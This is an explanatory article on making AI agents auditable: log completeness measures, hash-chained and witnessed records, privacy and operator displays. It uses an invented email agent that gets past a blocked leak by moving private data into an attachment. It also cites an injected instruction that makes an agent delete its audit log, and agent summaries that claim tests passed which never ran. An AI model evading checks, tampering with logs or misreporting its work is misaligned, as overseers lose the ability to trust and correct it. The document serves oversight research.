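When the courier complains the next day, an auditor can answer most of the company's questions from these entries. The private data came from the customer database, and the agent had asked for the whole customer record when the courier needed only an address. After the block, the agent removed the private data from the text and attached a file that contained it. The check passed this version because it examined only the text. The operator had the authority to approve the email but never saw the second attachment.

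Removing a single entry can change the conclusion. Without step 5, the run looks like an ordinary email with an attachment that shouldn't have been included. Without step 8, the company would probably conclude that the operator had approved a plainly visible customer record, and might discipline the wrong person.

At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read 36 words in nine seconds, so the operator almost certainly did not read all 150. But display time is only an upper limit on reading time. A long display time would not have shown that the operator read all the words, because someone can leave a window open without reading it.

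The record also doesn't show why the agent attached the file. The agent may have done so to get round the block, or because it judged that the courier would find the details useful. The company could store the model's reasoning trace (the text the model writes while working towards an action), but the trace may not accurately describe why the model acted.

### Five conditions for a usable record

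Nian and colleagues derive their five conditions from the parts of a verdict, each of which depends on a different condition. To reach a defensible verdict, an auditor has to identify the action, place it in context, decide whether it complied with policy, name who or what was responsible, and show that the evidence is sound.

| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | How the email record could fail it |
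|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Step 2 shows a query but not the data returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it happened | The block and the retry are missing |
| Policy checkability | Whether it complied with a stated rule | Step 8 does not list what the window displayed |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | Step 10 names the agent but not the person it acted for |
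| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | An administrator could have edited step 9 |

The first four conditions depend on the fifth. For that condition, Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels, from no protection to digitally signed records.

**Action recoverability** can be measured in two ways. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. If an agent takes 40 such actions and 36 appear, the rate is 36/40, or 0.90. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that each recorded action contains. Suppose each action needs five fields, and 27 of the 36 entries contain all five while the other 9 contain only two. The fidelity is then (27 × 1 + 9 × 0.4)/36, or 0.85. A log containing only "tool called" for every action would have perfect coverage but almost no fidelity.

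To calculate coverage, the auditor needs to get the total number of actions, 40 in this case, from somewhere other than the record under test. The auditor can run the agent on tasks in a test account and observe its actions independently, or count the actions in a log kept by someone else, such as the mail server's log of sent emails, which has the entry at step 11. The average can also mislead, since a rate of 0.90 would be alarming if the four missing actions were the only four approvals.

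**Lifecycle coverage** is the share of a run's phases that the record captures. The email run has eight phases: request, data gathering, first draft, policy check, retry, second check, approval and sending. If the software logged only successful steps, the first draft and the policy check that blocked it would be missing, and nothing would mark the second draft as a retry. The record would cover five of the eight phases, or 0.63. Nian and colleagues pair this figure with a "gap burden", the number of steps or length of time in the missing phases. The gap burden here is three steps, but a single missing phase could contain a thousand.

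They acknowledge that the measure has a weakness, because an auditor who finds no retry in a record cannot tell whether none took place or nobody logged it. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. In the email system, the policy check could write an entry every time it runs, even when it finds nothing, so that a missing entry would be a sign of trouble.

The main measure of **responsibility attribution** is the share of relevant actions for which the auditor can follow the whole responsibility chain. If the chain is complete for 24 of the 40 actions, the score is 0.60. An action missing from the record counts as a failure here too, so this agent could not have scored above 0.90.

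Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if all these figures reach thresholds that the deployer set in advance. They offer no guidance on the thresholds, and nobody has yet used all five conditions in a complete audit of a deployed system. No condition specifically covers the operator's screen, so a system can score perfectly without any record of what its operators saw. An auditor can prevent this by listing "what the window displayed" among the necessary fields for an approval, so that an approval logged without it lowers the fidelity score.

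### How one missing field can leave a rule undecidable

An auditor can tell from the email record whether the operator saw every attachment only because step 8 lists what was on the screen. If the approval window had not saved that list, the auditor could not tell from the record whether anyone had broken the rule on attachments, even if the company had logged every keystroke, every database query and every word the model wrote.

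Nian and colleagues state this as a formal proposition, limited to structural rules, which a machine can check from recorded fields (for example, "this tool requires prior approval"). A check returns *comply*, *violate* or *undecidable*. If even one required field is missing from every relevant entry, the result is undecidable, however many entries there are. The proof is that the auditor needs the relevant entries together to contain every required field, and combining entries that all lack a field cannot supply it.

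The paper calls this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the paper's definition. It is useful because deployers tend to reassure auditors with the volume of their logs. Before launch, a deployer can instead list the fields that each rule requires and check them against a sample record, which takes an afternoon.

The proposition is too strict for rules with several parts. Version 7 of the invented company's rules requires both approval by an authorised operator and a view of every attachment. If the record shows that the operator's authority had expired, the company has broken the rule, even if the record doesn't show what the window displayed. Under the definition, the rule would still count as undecidable because that field is missing. An auditor can avoid this by splitting such a rule in two and checking each part separately.

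Auditors can sometimes also use evidence from outside the record. If the record gives the version of the approval window, the auditor may be able to run that version again with the same email and see what it leaves out. This is less certain than a saved image, because screen size or a personal setting might have changed the display, but it requires recording only one extra field.

The corresponding measure is the share of rules for which the auditor can decide whether the agent complied. If the auditor can decide this for 9 of a company's 12 rules, the share is 0.75. This doesn't measure compliance, since the share would still be 0.75 if the agent had broken all nine rules. It also weights all rules equally, though the three undecidable rules may matter most.

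Many important rules, such as "Do not disclose anything that could identify the customer", require judgement and are not structural. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem. A deployer can make part of the disclosure rule checkable by having the database label each private field it returns. A machine could then search outgoing mail for the labelled values. It would find a copied date of birth but miss the sentence "she turns forty on Friday".

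### What the scan of open-source agents measured

Nian and colleagues report an automated scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these are security flaws and that the scan did not measure auditability. They treat the figure as indirect evidence that the more demanding requirements of auditing are unlikely to be met either. This inference has some merit, because an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to corrupt the log. But an agent's security doesn't determine how much it records, and one with careless input checks could still keep a full record of everything it did.

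The number 617 is uncertain even as a count of security flaws. The scanner placed only 134 of the findings in its highest confidence tier. Some of the same researchers later ran a newer version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and its automatic triage classified 615 of the 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of these likely false alarms came from OpenClaw's deliberate policy of trusting its extensions, so the same proportion need not apply to the six projects. Members of the team also built the scanner. It would be much more persuasive to test each project directly, by running it on tasks with known actions and calculating its coverage and fidelity.

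### Linking entries across agents and organisations

In the invented record, one agent did everything and one company held nearly all the entries. Nian and colleagues describe a harder case, in which agent A gives a task to agent B. B uses an add-on written by a third party, the add-on calls an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call to the service, the auditor can see what executed the call but not that A started the task or how B came to use that add-on.

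Good logging of individual tool calls does not solve this. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program built by members of their team that intercepts each tool call and records the tool, arguments, output, time and policy decision. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so such recording need not slow an agent noticeably. But Aegis captures only the immediate executor and the session, and its record of the earlier links in the chain is incomplete.

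Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to keep the links. Their document is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The user's software, the agent and each outside service write their own records, and every request between them carries some shared information:

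- a run identifier, which is the same in every record of the run;
- a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to this one;
- the identity of whoever is acting, and of the person or organisation on whose behalf they act;
- the chain of delegation so far, to which participants may add but from which they may not remove anyone.

In the email case, the courier's tracking service would store its own entry with run R-4417, a pointer to the agent's query, and the chain "P-12, email agent". The service would record the request as it arrived, so an auditor could check the agent's record against one kept by a party with no stake in the matter. Pointers to parent steps also preserve the order of events. Two companies' clocks can differ by a couple of seconds, which would be enough for the timestamps to place the policy check at step 5 before the draft it checked.

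The format is limited here because each sample record in the draft has only one parent, while step 4 of the email record has two. The agent drafted the email from both the customer's data and the tracking result. If the record kept only one parent, the auditor would have to guess which source the private data came from.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz define four types of record. *Interaction records* contain prompts, responses, approvals and refusals. *Action records* describe what took effect, such as a sent email. *Delegation records* show who gave which authority to whom and the limits on it, such as an expiry time. *Authorisation transition records* show each change in what an agent may do, so an auditor can work out its permissions at any moment in the run.

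Their samples show why the last type is useful. In one, an agent creates a calendar event for a user at 10:00. In another, with the same run identifier, the user grants permission at 10:02 to write to the calendar. The samples are only illustrations, but an auditor who found these entries in a real run would have to ask whether the agent had acted before it had permission or the record lacked an earlier grant. An action log alone would show only that the agent successfully created the event.

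Shared identifiers work only if everyone cooperates. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their design cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among all the parties. A deployer should probably require linked records in its contracts with outside services, because an auditor will have no power to require them afterwards.

### Formats that exist today

A deployer can take some field names from existing conventions. The most widely supported starting point is probably OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for logs and traces. Its basic unit is the "span", a timed entry for one operation. The database company Greptime (2026) explains that ordinary software tracing has spans for web requests and database calls but none for an agent's work. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add them. The software company TrueFoundry lists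 operations for creating and invoking an agent, planning, and executing a tool.

An auditor should first check whether the software is set to record the text of prompts and responses. In the OpenAI example that Greptime gives, this setting is off by default, so the log records that the agent called the model and how long the call took, but not the text. There are good privacy reasons for this default, but a company that discovers it after a complaint will have a log with high coverage and low fidelity, and no copy of either draft.

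The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had the status "Development". According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project has since moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository, which an undated page by TrueFoundry describes as still in development. Field names may change between versions, so each entry should state which version it follows.

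The audit trail proposed in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) follows a model from training data through further training and testing to release and monitoring. It records approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside technical events, so that they are not lost in email threads. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The investigators need to know which version was live at the time, which instructions and settings it had, who approved its release and whether anyone had made an emergency change.

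For the email agent, a trail like this would add information missing from the record of the run. Step 7 shows that version 3.1 of the policy check examined only the text, but not who released that version or whether someone had noticed the gap and signed a waiver because the deadline was close. The answer could shift much of the responsibility from the operator to a manager who never touched the email. Nian and colleagues regard this work as complementary to their own, because the trail's events include the start of further training and the completion of a deployment but not tool calls, retries or handovers between agents.

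Ojewale and colleagues also describe a hospital that finds delays in following up abnormal test results after its doctors start using an assistant that drafts their notes. The hospital would need to know, among other things, how often doctors accepted the drafts with minimal edits. That figure depends on many runs, so the hospital can calculate it only if every run stores the draft and the final text in the same form.

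| Format | What an entry describes | Where the approver appears | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | One operation by a model, agent or tool | Not among the agent operations that TrueFoundry lists | In development; field names may change |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | An interaction, action, delegation or change of permission | Approvals and refusals, with the approver's identity | First version, May 2026; expires on 19 November 2026 unless renewed or replaced; not a standard |
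| Ojewale and colleagues | An event in the life of the model, or a decision about it | Approvals and waivers for models and releases | Preprint of January 2026, with an open-source Python library; not a standard |

None of the three formats has an entry for the approval window. The closest is Kuehlewind and Birkholz's interaction record, which they describe as covering what the parties said and decided, but not the layout of the screen or the time spent on it. It is also the only one of their four types for which they give no sample. A deployer that adopts any of these formats will have to add its own entry like step 8. The approval window should write that entry, because the agent can record which files it submitted for approval but not which of them reached the screen.

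## Keeping the record trustworthy and private

Step 8 of the email record clears the operator, because it shows that the approval window did not display the customer record. An administrator who wanted to blame the operator would only have to move one item from "not displayed" to "displayed". In an ordinary database this takes a single command and may leave no sign. An auditor therefore needs a way to check that nobody has changed the record since the run.

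### Four layers of protection

**Append-only storage** accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones, including deletion. This prevents accidental changes and casual tampering, but an administrator can often switch the restriction off.

**A hash chain** makes changes to the log detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different fingerprint. The logging software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so each one depends on all the entries before it.

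**A digital signature** ties the entries to a secret key that the logging software signs with. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to produce one.

**An outside copy** puts the latest fingerprint and the number of entries in the hands of another party, for example once an hour.

The chain below contains steps 7 to 9 of the email record and starts from an agreed value, 0000. Its fingerprints are invented and have four characters, whereas real ones usually have 64.

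| Entry | Content | Calculated from | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy check passed draft 2 after examining the text only | Entry 1 and 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | Approval window did not display the customer record | Entry 2 and 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | Operator P-12 approved after 9 seconds | Entry 3 and b27c | 81e4 |

Suppose the administrator changes entry 2 to indicate that the window did display the customer record. When the auditor recalculates the chain from the top, entry 1 still gives 3f9a. The altered entry 2 gives 5d06, but the stored fingerprint is b27c, so the check fails at entry 2.

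A more careful administrator also replaces b27c with 5d06. Entry 2 now passes, but entry 3 combined with 5d06 gives c913 instead of 81e4, so entry 3 fails. If the administrator also replaces 81e4 with c913, the whole chain passes. Only someone with a separate copy of 81e4 can then detect the change.

A secret key prevents this kind of rewriting by anyone who doesn't have it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the check caught all 500 attempts to tamper with chains that used such a key, including attempts to forge one entry and adjust the next to match. But the test assumed an attacker without the key, and a company under investigation can use its own key to sign a rewritten log. The top level of protection on Nian and colleagues' scale requires signatures but no outside copy, so an owner may still be able to rewrite a log that reaches that level.

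The outside copy also reveals whether someone has deleted entries from the end of the log. If the administrator deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself valid, so a log missing its last hour looks just like one that ended an hour earlier. In a short test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the check caught changed times, changed tools and forged signatures at the exact entry, but missed deletions from the end. With an hourly outside copy, someone could still rewrite or remove up to an hour of entries undetected.

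Protection also has to start when the software writes the entry. Nian and colleagues note that if a company's staff could edit a log in February and the company signs it in March, the signature protects the log only from March onward.

### What a valid chain leaves open

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, continues the email case with constructed records. A firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its agent's log is signed and chained, passes every check, and lists three emails with attachments sent to outsiders. The mail gateway, the server that all outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues treat the verdict on that email as undecidable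 until another record shows who sent it.

No check of the agent's own log could have settled the firm's claim. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails A and B, both with approval. In the other, it also sends email C without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs have identical contents, fingerprints and signatures. A method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot reliably show that every email had approval. The proof assumes that the agent or the team running it can omit an action from the log, a possibility an auditor has to rule out.

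Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one email that the agent certainly sent and that has no approval in a complete record of approvals.

A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the agent's chat window logged a named user's confirmation for another email, but the server that issues permissions had no approval on file. Nobody had altered the confirmation, but the agent's own software wrote it, and it proves only that the chat window recorded an event under that user's account.

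*Hearsay* (2026) proposes a second ledger, written by a process outside the agent's software, that records every request to the model and every reply. One check looks for events in the ledger that are missing from the agent's record, and another does the reverse. According to Zhao and colleagues, a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the outside log flagged all 28. The test was small, but the first result is expected, because a hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one. *Hearsay* also found that examiners who received the ledger along with the record answered no better, so it makes sense to have a program compare the two.

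A component that the agent does not control should therefore write the record. In the email case, the mail server would record what left the company, the database would record the queries, and the approval window would record the approval. All three would write to storage that the agent's account cannot change. In an example from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), an instruction hidden in customer feedback leads an agent to issue a database command that reads the user table and then deletes the audit log.

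Recording software that runs inside the agent's program is a weaker choice. Aegis works partly in this way, and its developers say it does not cover calls that bypass it. Recording at the only server that can send email is much harder to bypass. Staff should be separated too, because a team that runs the agent, the gateway and the log can alter all three. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, covered in a later section, also involved falsified records.

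### Blockchain or a simpler witness

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, as the outside witness. Its recorder groups events into batches of, say, 100 and reduces each batch to one fingerprint. It publishes that fingerprint with a pointer to the previous one, while the events stay with the company.

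They tested the layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event, because in their design an event's fingerprint is stored only in the next entry. The batch fingerprints detected the changes that the chain missed. Fingerprints had to be published to detect a fork, in which a company keeps two versions of its history and shows each to a different person. Each version is valid by itself, so the second can be detected only by checking it against a fingerprint that the company cannot take back.

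Any witness that keeps the fingerprint could do the same. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the blockchain with timestamp services and public logs but did not test those alternatives. Their main argument is that two companies in a dispute may never have agreed on whom to trust, and with a public blockchain they don't have to. This advantage is real but limited, because the companies still have to know which blockchain entries belong to which recorder. They also need a separate arrangement for handing over the events, since a fingerprint is useless without the data behind it, which a company may lose or withhold.

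The price depends on the blockchain. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues project $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. An agent that does 2,000 runs a day at 50 steps each produces 100,000 events daily, so the deployer would pay about $420 for six months on the cheaper network. Fees fluctuate, but at this level they are too low to be the deciding factor in whether to use a blockchain.

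*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues for blockchains on the grounds that a log the operator controls still requires trust in the operator. That is true, but the same argument supports using any outside witness, whether or not it is a blockchain. *Right to History* (2026) objects that a blockchain is far too heavy for an agent on one personal computer. This objection concerns private blockchains, which need several machines to agree on each entry, and is weaker against occasionally publishing a fingerprint of the log on an existing network.

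The simpler arrangement is probably better for a single deployer with a known auditor. Every hour, the logging software sends the latest fingerprint and entry count to the auditor and gets a dated signature from a timestamp service. If the deployer might show different versions of the log to different people, several witnesses can sign each fingerprint before anyone accepts it, as *NovaFabric* (2026) does. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves accept that cheaper witnesses may be preferable where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. Publishing to a blockchain makes most sense between companies that deal with each other through agents and have no contract in which to name a witness.

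### What protection costs

The cryptography takes very little time. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls, reports that writing one chained entry takes 0.73 microseconds. The other figures include progressively more work, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Typical time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Governed MCP | 0.73 microseconds per entry | Writing a chained entry |
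| Agent Flight Recorder | 47.6 microseconds per event | Formatting, chaining and batching |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | About 174 microseconds per request with one tool call | All identity, trust and policy checks |
| Aegis | 8.3 milliseconds per tool call | Interception, a round trip to a local server, risk scan and policy check |

The 48 microseconds per event reported in the *Agent Flight Recorder* paper is the total logging time, although the paper describes it as added time. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds, so protection added about 27, or less than three seconds of computing a day for 100,000 events. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder prepares and signs a transaction when a batch closes. Most of the workloads were synthetic, but a replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed the same pattern.

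Nian and colleagues, who include two of the three Aegis authors, concede that independent replication would strengthen their case. The delay measurement covers 1,000 consecutive calls, and Yuan and colleagues do not list signing among the steps measured. Even so, a delay several times longer would hardly matter compared with a model's response time.

Nian and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 1.2% for the Aegis filter, which wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless tool calls. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled an attack. These are errors by the filter, not errors in the log, and a recorder without a filter would not make them. If the agent makes ten tool calls in each of its 2,000 daily runs, the same rate would produce 240 false alarms a day. Operators who have to clear them may stop reading the alarms, which could easily be a bigger problem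 than the milliseconds of delay. Yuan and colleagues say that exceptions for particular tools can reduce the number of false alarms.

### Full records and privacy

Protecting the record does not limit what it reveals. The argument for keeping a full record is that nobody knows in advance which field an investigator will need. In the email case, for instance, the key evidence was one database result and one screen image. The approval rule in Zhao and colleagues' example depends on the recipient and the exact attachment, so if the log omits them, an investigator cannot tell from it whether an approval covered the email. A company with something to hide may also use privacy as an excuse to record very little.

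Logging everything puts customers' privacy at risk. If a customer's date of birth appears in a database result, a draft and an attached file, the log becomes a second customer database, perhaps open to engineers who have no right to use the first. Tool arguments can also contain passwords and access keys, so anyone who steals the log may get into other systems.

Operators also have reason to worry, because a record that shows a nine-second approval also shows how fast each person works all day, how often they reject drafts and when they take breaks. If operators expect managers to use these times against them, they may leave each window open a little longer before clicking. The data would then still be intrusive but would no longer show how carefully anyone reads.

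Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data-protection rules, which require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. They list possible remedies but do not establish which would leave a record good enough for an audit. The deployer can ease much of the conflict, though, by separating a run's structure from its content. Daily monitoring mostly requires the steps, times and versions. Investigators need the full text of a few runs, and the deployer can keep that text locked until they need it.

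The logging software should remove passwords and access keys before it adds an entry to the chain, because removing them later would break the chain. For a private field such as a date of birth, it can store a fingerprint made with a secret key. An auditor can then check that the value in the database result matches the one in the outgoing file without reading either. An ordinary fingerprint would not protect the date, because a century has only about 36,500 dates and a computer can fingerprint them all almost instantly to find the match.

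**Separate keys limit what an auditor can read.** Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content and store it outside the chain, which contains only its fingerprint. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the others. However, the software derives these keys from a batch key, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a court order, can open the whole batch.

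The same design complicates deletion, because the batch key can regenerate a destroyed event key, and a master secret can regenerate the batch key. A deployer that expects deletion requests should probably give each customer a random key instead. Destroying that key makes the customer's data unreadable in every run, and the chain still passes its checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether this counts as erasure under the EU's data-protection law depends partly on what the remaining entries reveal.

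**Give each role only what it needs.** For the email agent, the rules might look like this:

| Role | Opens routinely | Opens only with a recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Steps, times, versions and errors | The content of a failed run |
| Operator | Their own approvals and saved screens | Nothing further |
| Operator's manager | Totals for the whole team | One person's record, under the rule on discipline |
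| Auditor | The structure of all runs and the content of the sample | Content outside the sample |

The system should log each opening of protected content, including by administrators. Somebody outside the agent's team should hold the keys.

**Before recording starts, the deployer should agree with operators on a written rule that limits the use of the data for staff discipline.** Managers could use the data to fix the display, the workload and the training, but not to rank people by speed or punish a single missed fault. Deliberate misconduct, such as lending someone an approval account, would be an exception, and the operator would see the full record before responding. A complete ban on disciplinary use would go too far where lives are at stake. Uber, for example, had good reason to act when its cameras showed test-car operators using their phones. For an email approver, it is reasonable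 to forgive some carelessness in order to get honest data.

**Set deletion dates.** Six months, the legal minimum for high-risk systems in the EU, is about 183 days. At 20 KB a step, the storage works out as follows:

- 2,000 runs × 50 steps × 20 KB = 2 GB a day
- 2 GB × 183 days = 366 GB

This fits on one ordinary disk, so storage costs are a weak reason to record less. The estimate assumes that the software stores each piece of text once and refers to it by its fingerprint. Many agents send the model the entire conversation again at every step, and a log that saved each request in full would grow much faster. If each step adds 20 KB, a run of 50 steps would take up 25.5 MB instead of 1 MB, and the six-month total would exceed 9 TB.

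The deployer can delete content after 183 days and keep the chain for longer. The chain takes up only about 9 GB over the same period, at the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured. When someone complains, the deployer should suspend deletion for the runs the complaint concerns. If complaints often arrive after eight months, the deployer has good reason to keep content longer than the minimum.

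Each scheduled deletion should leave an entry giving its date and the rule behind it, so that an auditor can distinguish it from tampering. Losing data before its scheduled deletion is a fault even if nobody meant harm. In another part of Zhao and colleagues' example, the firm lost an hour of its permission log while moving it to new storage, and the auditor could not tell whether an email sent in that hour had approval. Zhao and colleagues report the loss as a separate record-keeping finding and do not count the email as a violation.

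## Showing operators what the AI is doing

The operator who approves the email has perhaps half a minute and sees only what the software displays, whereas an auditor can spend a week on the record of a single run. The display should let the operator answer six questions at any point in a shift.

| Question | Feature that answers it | Example from the email case |
|---|---|---|
| What is the agent doing? | Action ledger in plain language | "10:02: read the full customer record (14 fields)" |
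| Why? | Links to sources | The address in the draft opens the database entry it came from |
| What will it do next? | Plan preview, with flags on irreversible actions | "Next: send to an outside company. Cannot be undone" |
| How sure is it? | Confidence figure that the deployer has tested | "Of drafts rated like this one, 94 in 100 were right last month" |
| What has changed since yesterday? | Change notices | "New version of the policy check since 8:00" |
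| How can I stop or undo it? | Pause and undo | A pause button, and a ten-minute hold on outgoing mail |

### Filling the ledger from the log

The easiest way to fill an action ledger is to let the agent write it. Coding agents already work this way, usually giving the developer a summary of their work when they finish a task. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

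A short summary has to leave out most of a long log, and the 9.4% figure counts reading a file the same as deleting one. More seriously, some summaries included results that no action supported. In one, all tests were reported as passed, but the agent had searched the test files without running them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common this is, because the judgments of the language model they used to check the claims matched a human coder's on only 56% of a sample of 99.

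The study also found that an agent's summary matched the log when the agent did what it had planned, but the further the agent departed from its plan, the more the summary resembled the original plan. A ledger that relies on the agent's own account would therefore be least accurate in the runs that didn't go as the operator expected.

The software should instead use fixed templates to build the ledger from log entries, so that a query for all fields always appears as "read the full customer record". If the agent claims a result, such as "the address is now correct", the ledger should link to the action that checked it or mark the claim as unverified.

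A plan preview also needs updating as the agent works, because agents in these sessions abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Developers were no more likely to correct the work later when an agent had strayed from its plan, so the display should mark a change of plan without presenting it as a fault.

### Confidence, changes and control

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) recommends confidence scores to help operators judge how reliable an output is. But a score is useful only if the deployer has compared it with actual results. If an agent rated 200 past drafts at 95% and reviewers found faults in 30 of them, only 85% were right. The fault rate was 15%, three times the 5% that the score implied, so the deployer should correct the score or remove it. The label must also specify what the score measures. An agent may be 95%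 sure that a draft answers a courier's question, but that score doesn't measure whether the draft discloses private data.

Change notices should cover the model, the policy check, the approval window, the working rules and, if the agent has one, its memory. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents that accompanies the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that an agent that retains information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when the deployer approved it. Some of the most useful notices will come from people. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, argues that colleagues as well as the system should help explain an AI's behaviour. An operator who discovers that the agent sometimes attaches whole customer records should be able to pin a note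 about it for the next shift.

Bengio and colleagues cite Singapore's guidance on when agents should flag an action, which requires human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. The deployer sets the thresholds. If the system flags every email, approval fatigue will make the flags useless.

The pause control has to work outside the agent's reasoning so the agent cannot interfere with it. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of responses, from slowing the agent down to shutting it off permanently, and recommend that operators be able to redirect an agent without ending the whole task. They also report a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into bundles that an operator can reverse together. That would work for database changes but not for a delivered email, so the nearest equivalent is to hold each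 email for ten minutes after approval before sending it.

Operators also need to know that they are allowed to use these controls. EDPS describes a Polish employment service that let its advisers override an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

### The approval window before and after

This redesign of the approval window from the invented record uses only information that the company's software already had.

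| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What will go out | Recipient, text, delivery form | The same, plus the customer record, open at the date of birth and the note about late payments |
| What happened earlier | Nothing | "Policy check blocked draft 1: date of birth and payment data. Draft 2 removes them from the text and adds a file" |
| Why | Nothing | Links from the address to the database entry, and to the tracking result "address incomplete" |
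| Rule checks | Nothing | "Text: passed. Attachments: not checked" |
| Confidence | Nothing | No figure, because the company has not tested one |
| Changes | Nothing | "None since yesterday" |
| What happens next | Nothing | "Goes to an outside company. You can recall it for ten minutes" |
| Controls | Approve, reject | Send, remove a file, edit, reject, pause the agent |

With the new window, the operator who approved the email after nine seconds would have seen the private data, the reason for the earlier block and a button to remove the file.

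A display needs a third state, "not checked", in addition to "passed" and "failed". If a policy check passes an email draft but does not cover the attachments, a green tick beside "policy check" would be accurate, but most people would take it to cover the whole email. "Attachments: not checked" may therefore be the most useful line in the window.

The extra lines contain about 60 words, which take 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. An operator with 300 approvals a day would spend another 75 minutes reading them. The company could save most of that time by opening the full window only when an email has attachments or an earlier draft was blocked. It should also extend the policy check to attachments rather than rely on the display alone.

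### The Minimal Explanation Packet

The redesigned window combines an account of the run with evidence for it. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposed standard for such combinations, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which has three parts. For the email run, they would contain the following:

- **Plan summary:** find out why order 5530 did not arrive, then send the courier the correct address.
- **Tool inputs and outputs:** a database query for all fields, with the 14 fields returned, and a tracking query, with the result "address incomplete".
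- **Rule checks:** draft 1 blocked; the text of draft 2 passed, its attachments not checked.

The packet comes from a 2026 paper by Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, led by researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto. *From Features to Actions* defines a packet more generally, as an explanation that a person can read, the evidence and context behind it, and signals of how far to trust it, such as whether replaying the run gives consistent results.

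They developed it because older methods explain one output at a time. Such a method can score how much each word in a job advertisement contributed to a program's decision to label the job as IT, but it cannot find where a run of fifty steps went wrong. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly argues that explaining each component separately cannot reveal failures caused by how components interact over time.

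Bengio and colleagues cite the Vector Institute paper to support the need for both "process-time" and "outcome-time" explanations. The paper distinguishes explaining a single prediction from explaining a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states, actions and observations in a run, but it does not use those two terms. They are still useful for designing a display. A process-time explanation, such as "draft 1 blocked, writing another", reaches the operator while there is still time to redirect the agent. An outcome-time explanation accompanies the finished email and helps the operator judge it.

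Chaduvula and colleagues tested the rule-check part on 50 airline customer-service tasks. A language model read the log of each run and marked violations of six rules of good conduct. The clearest warning sign was an agent losing track of the state of its task, which happened in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. But the model marked incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), so an operator could have learned little from a red mark for tool use about whether the run was failing. These percentages are based on very few runs, and they imply 31 successes, while the paper's list of results has 28. A deployer should test each indicator on its own agent before showing it to operators. The experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show whether the packet helps anyone catch a fault.

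### When explanations mislead and when they help

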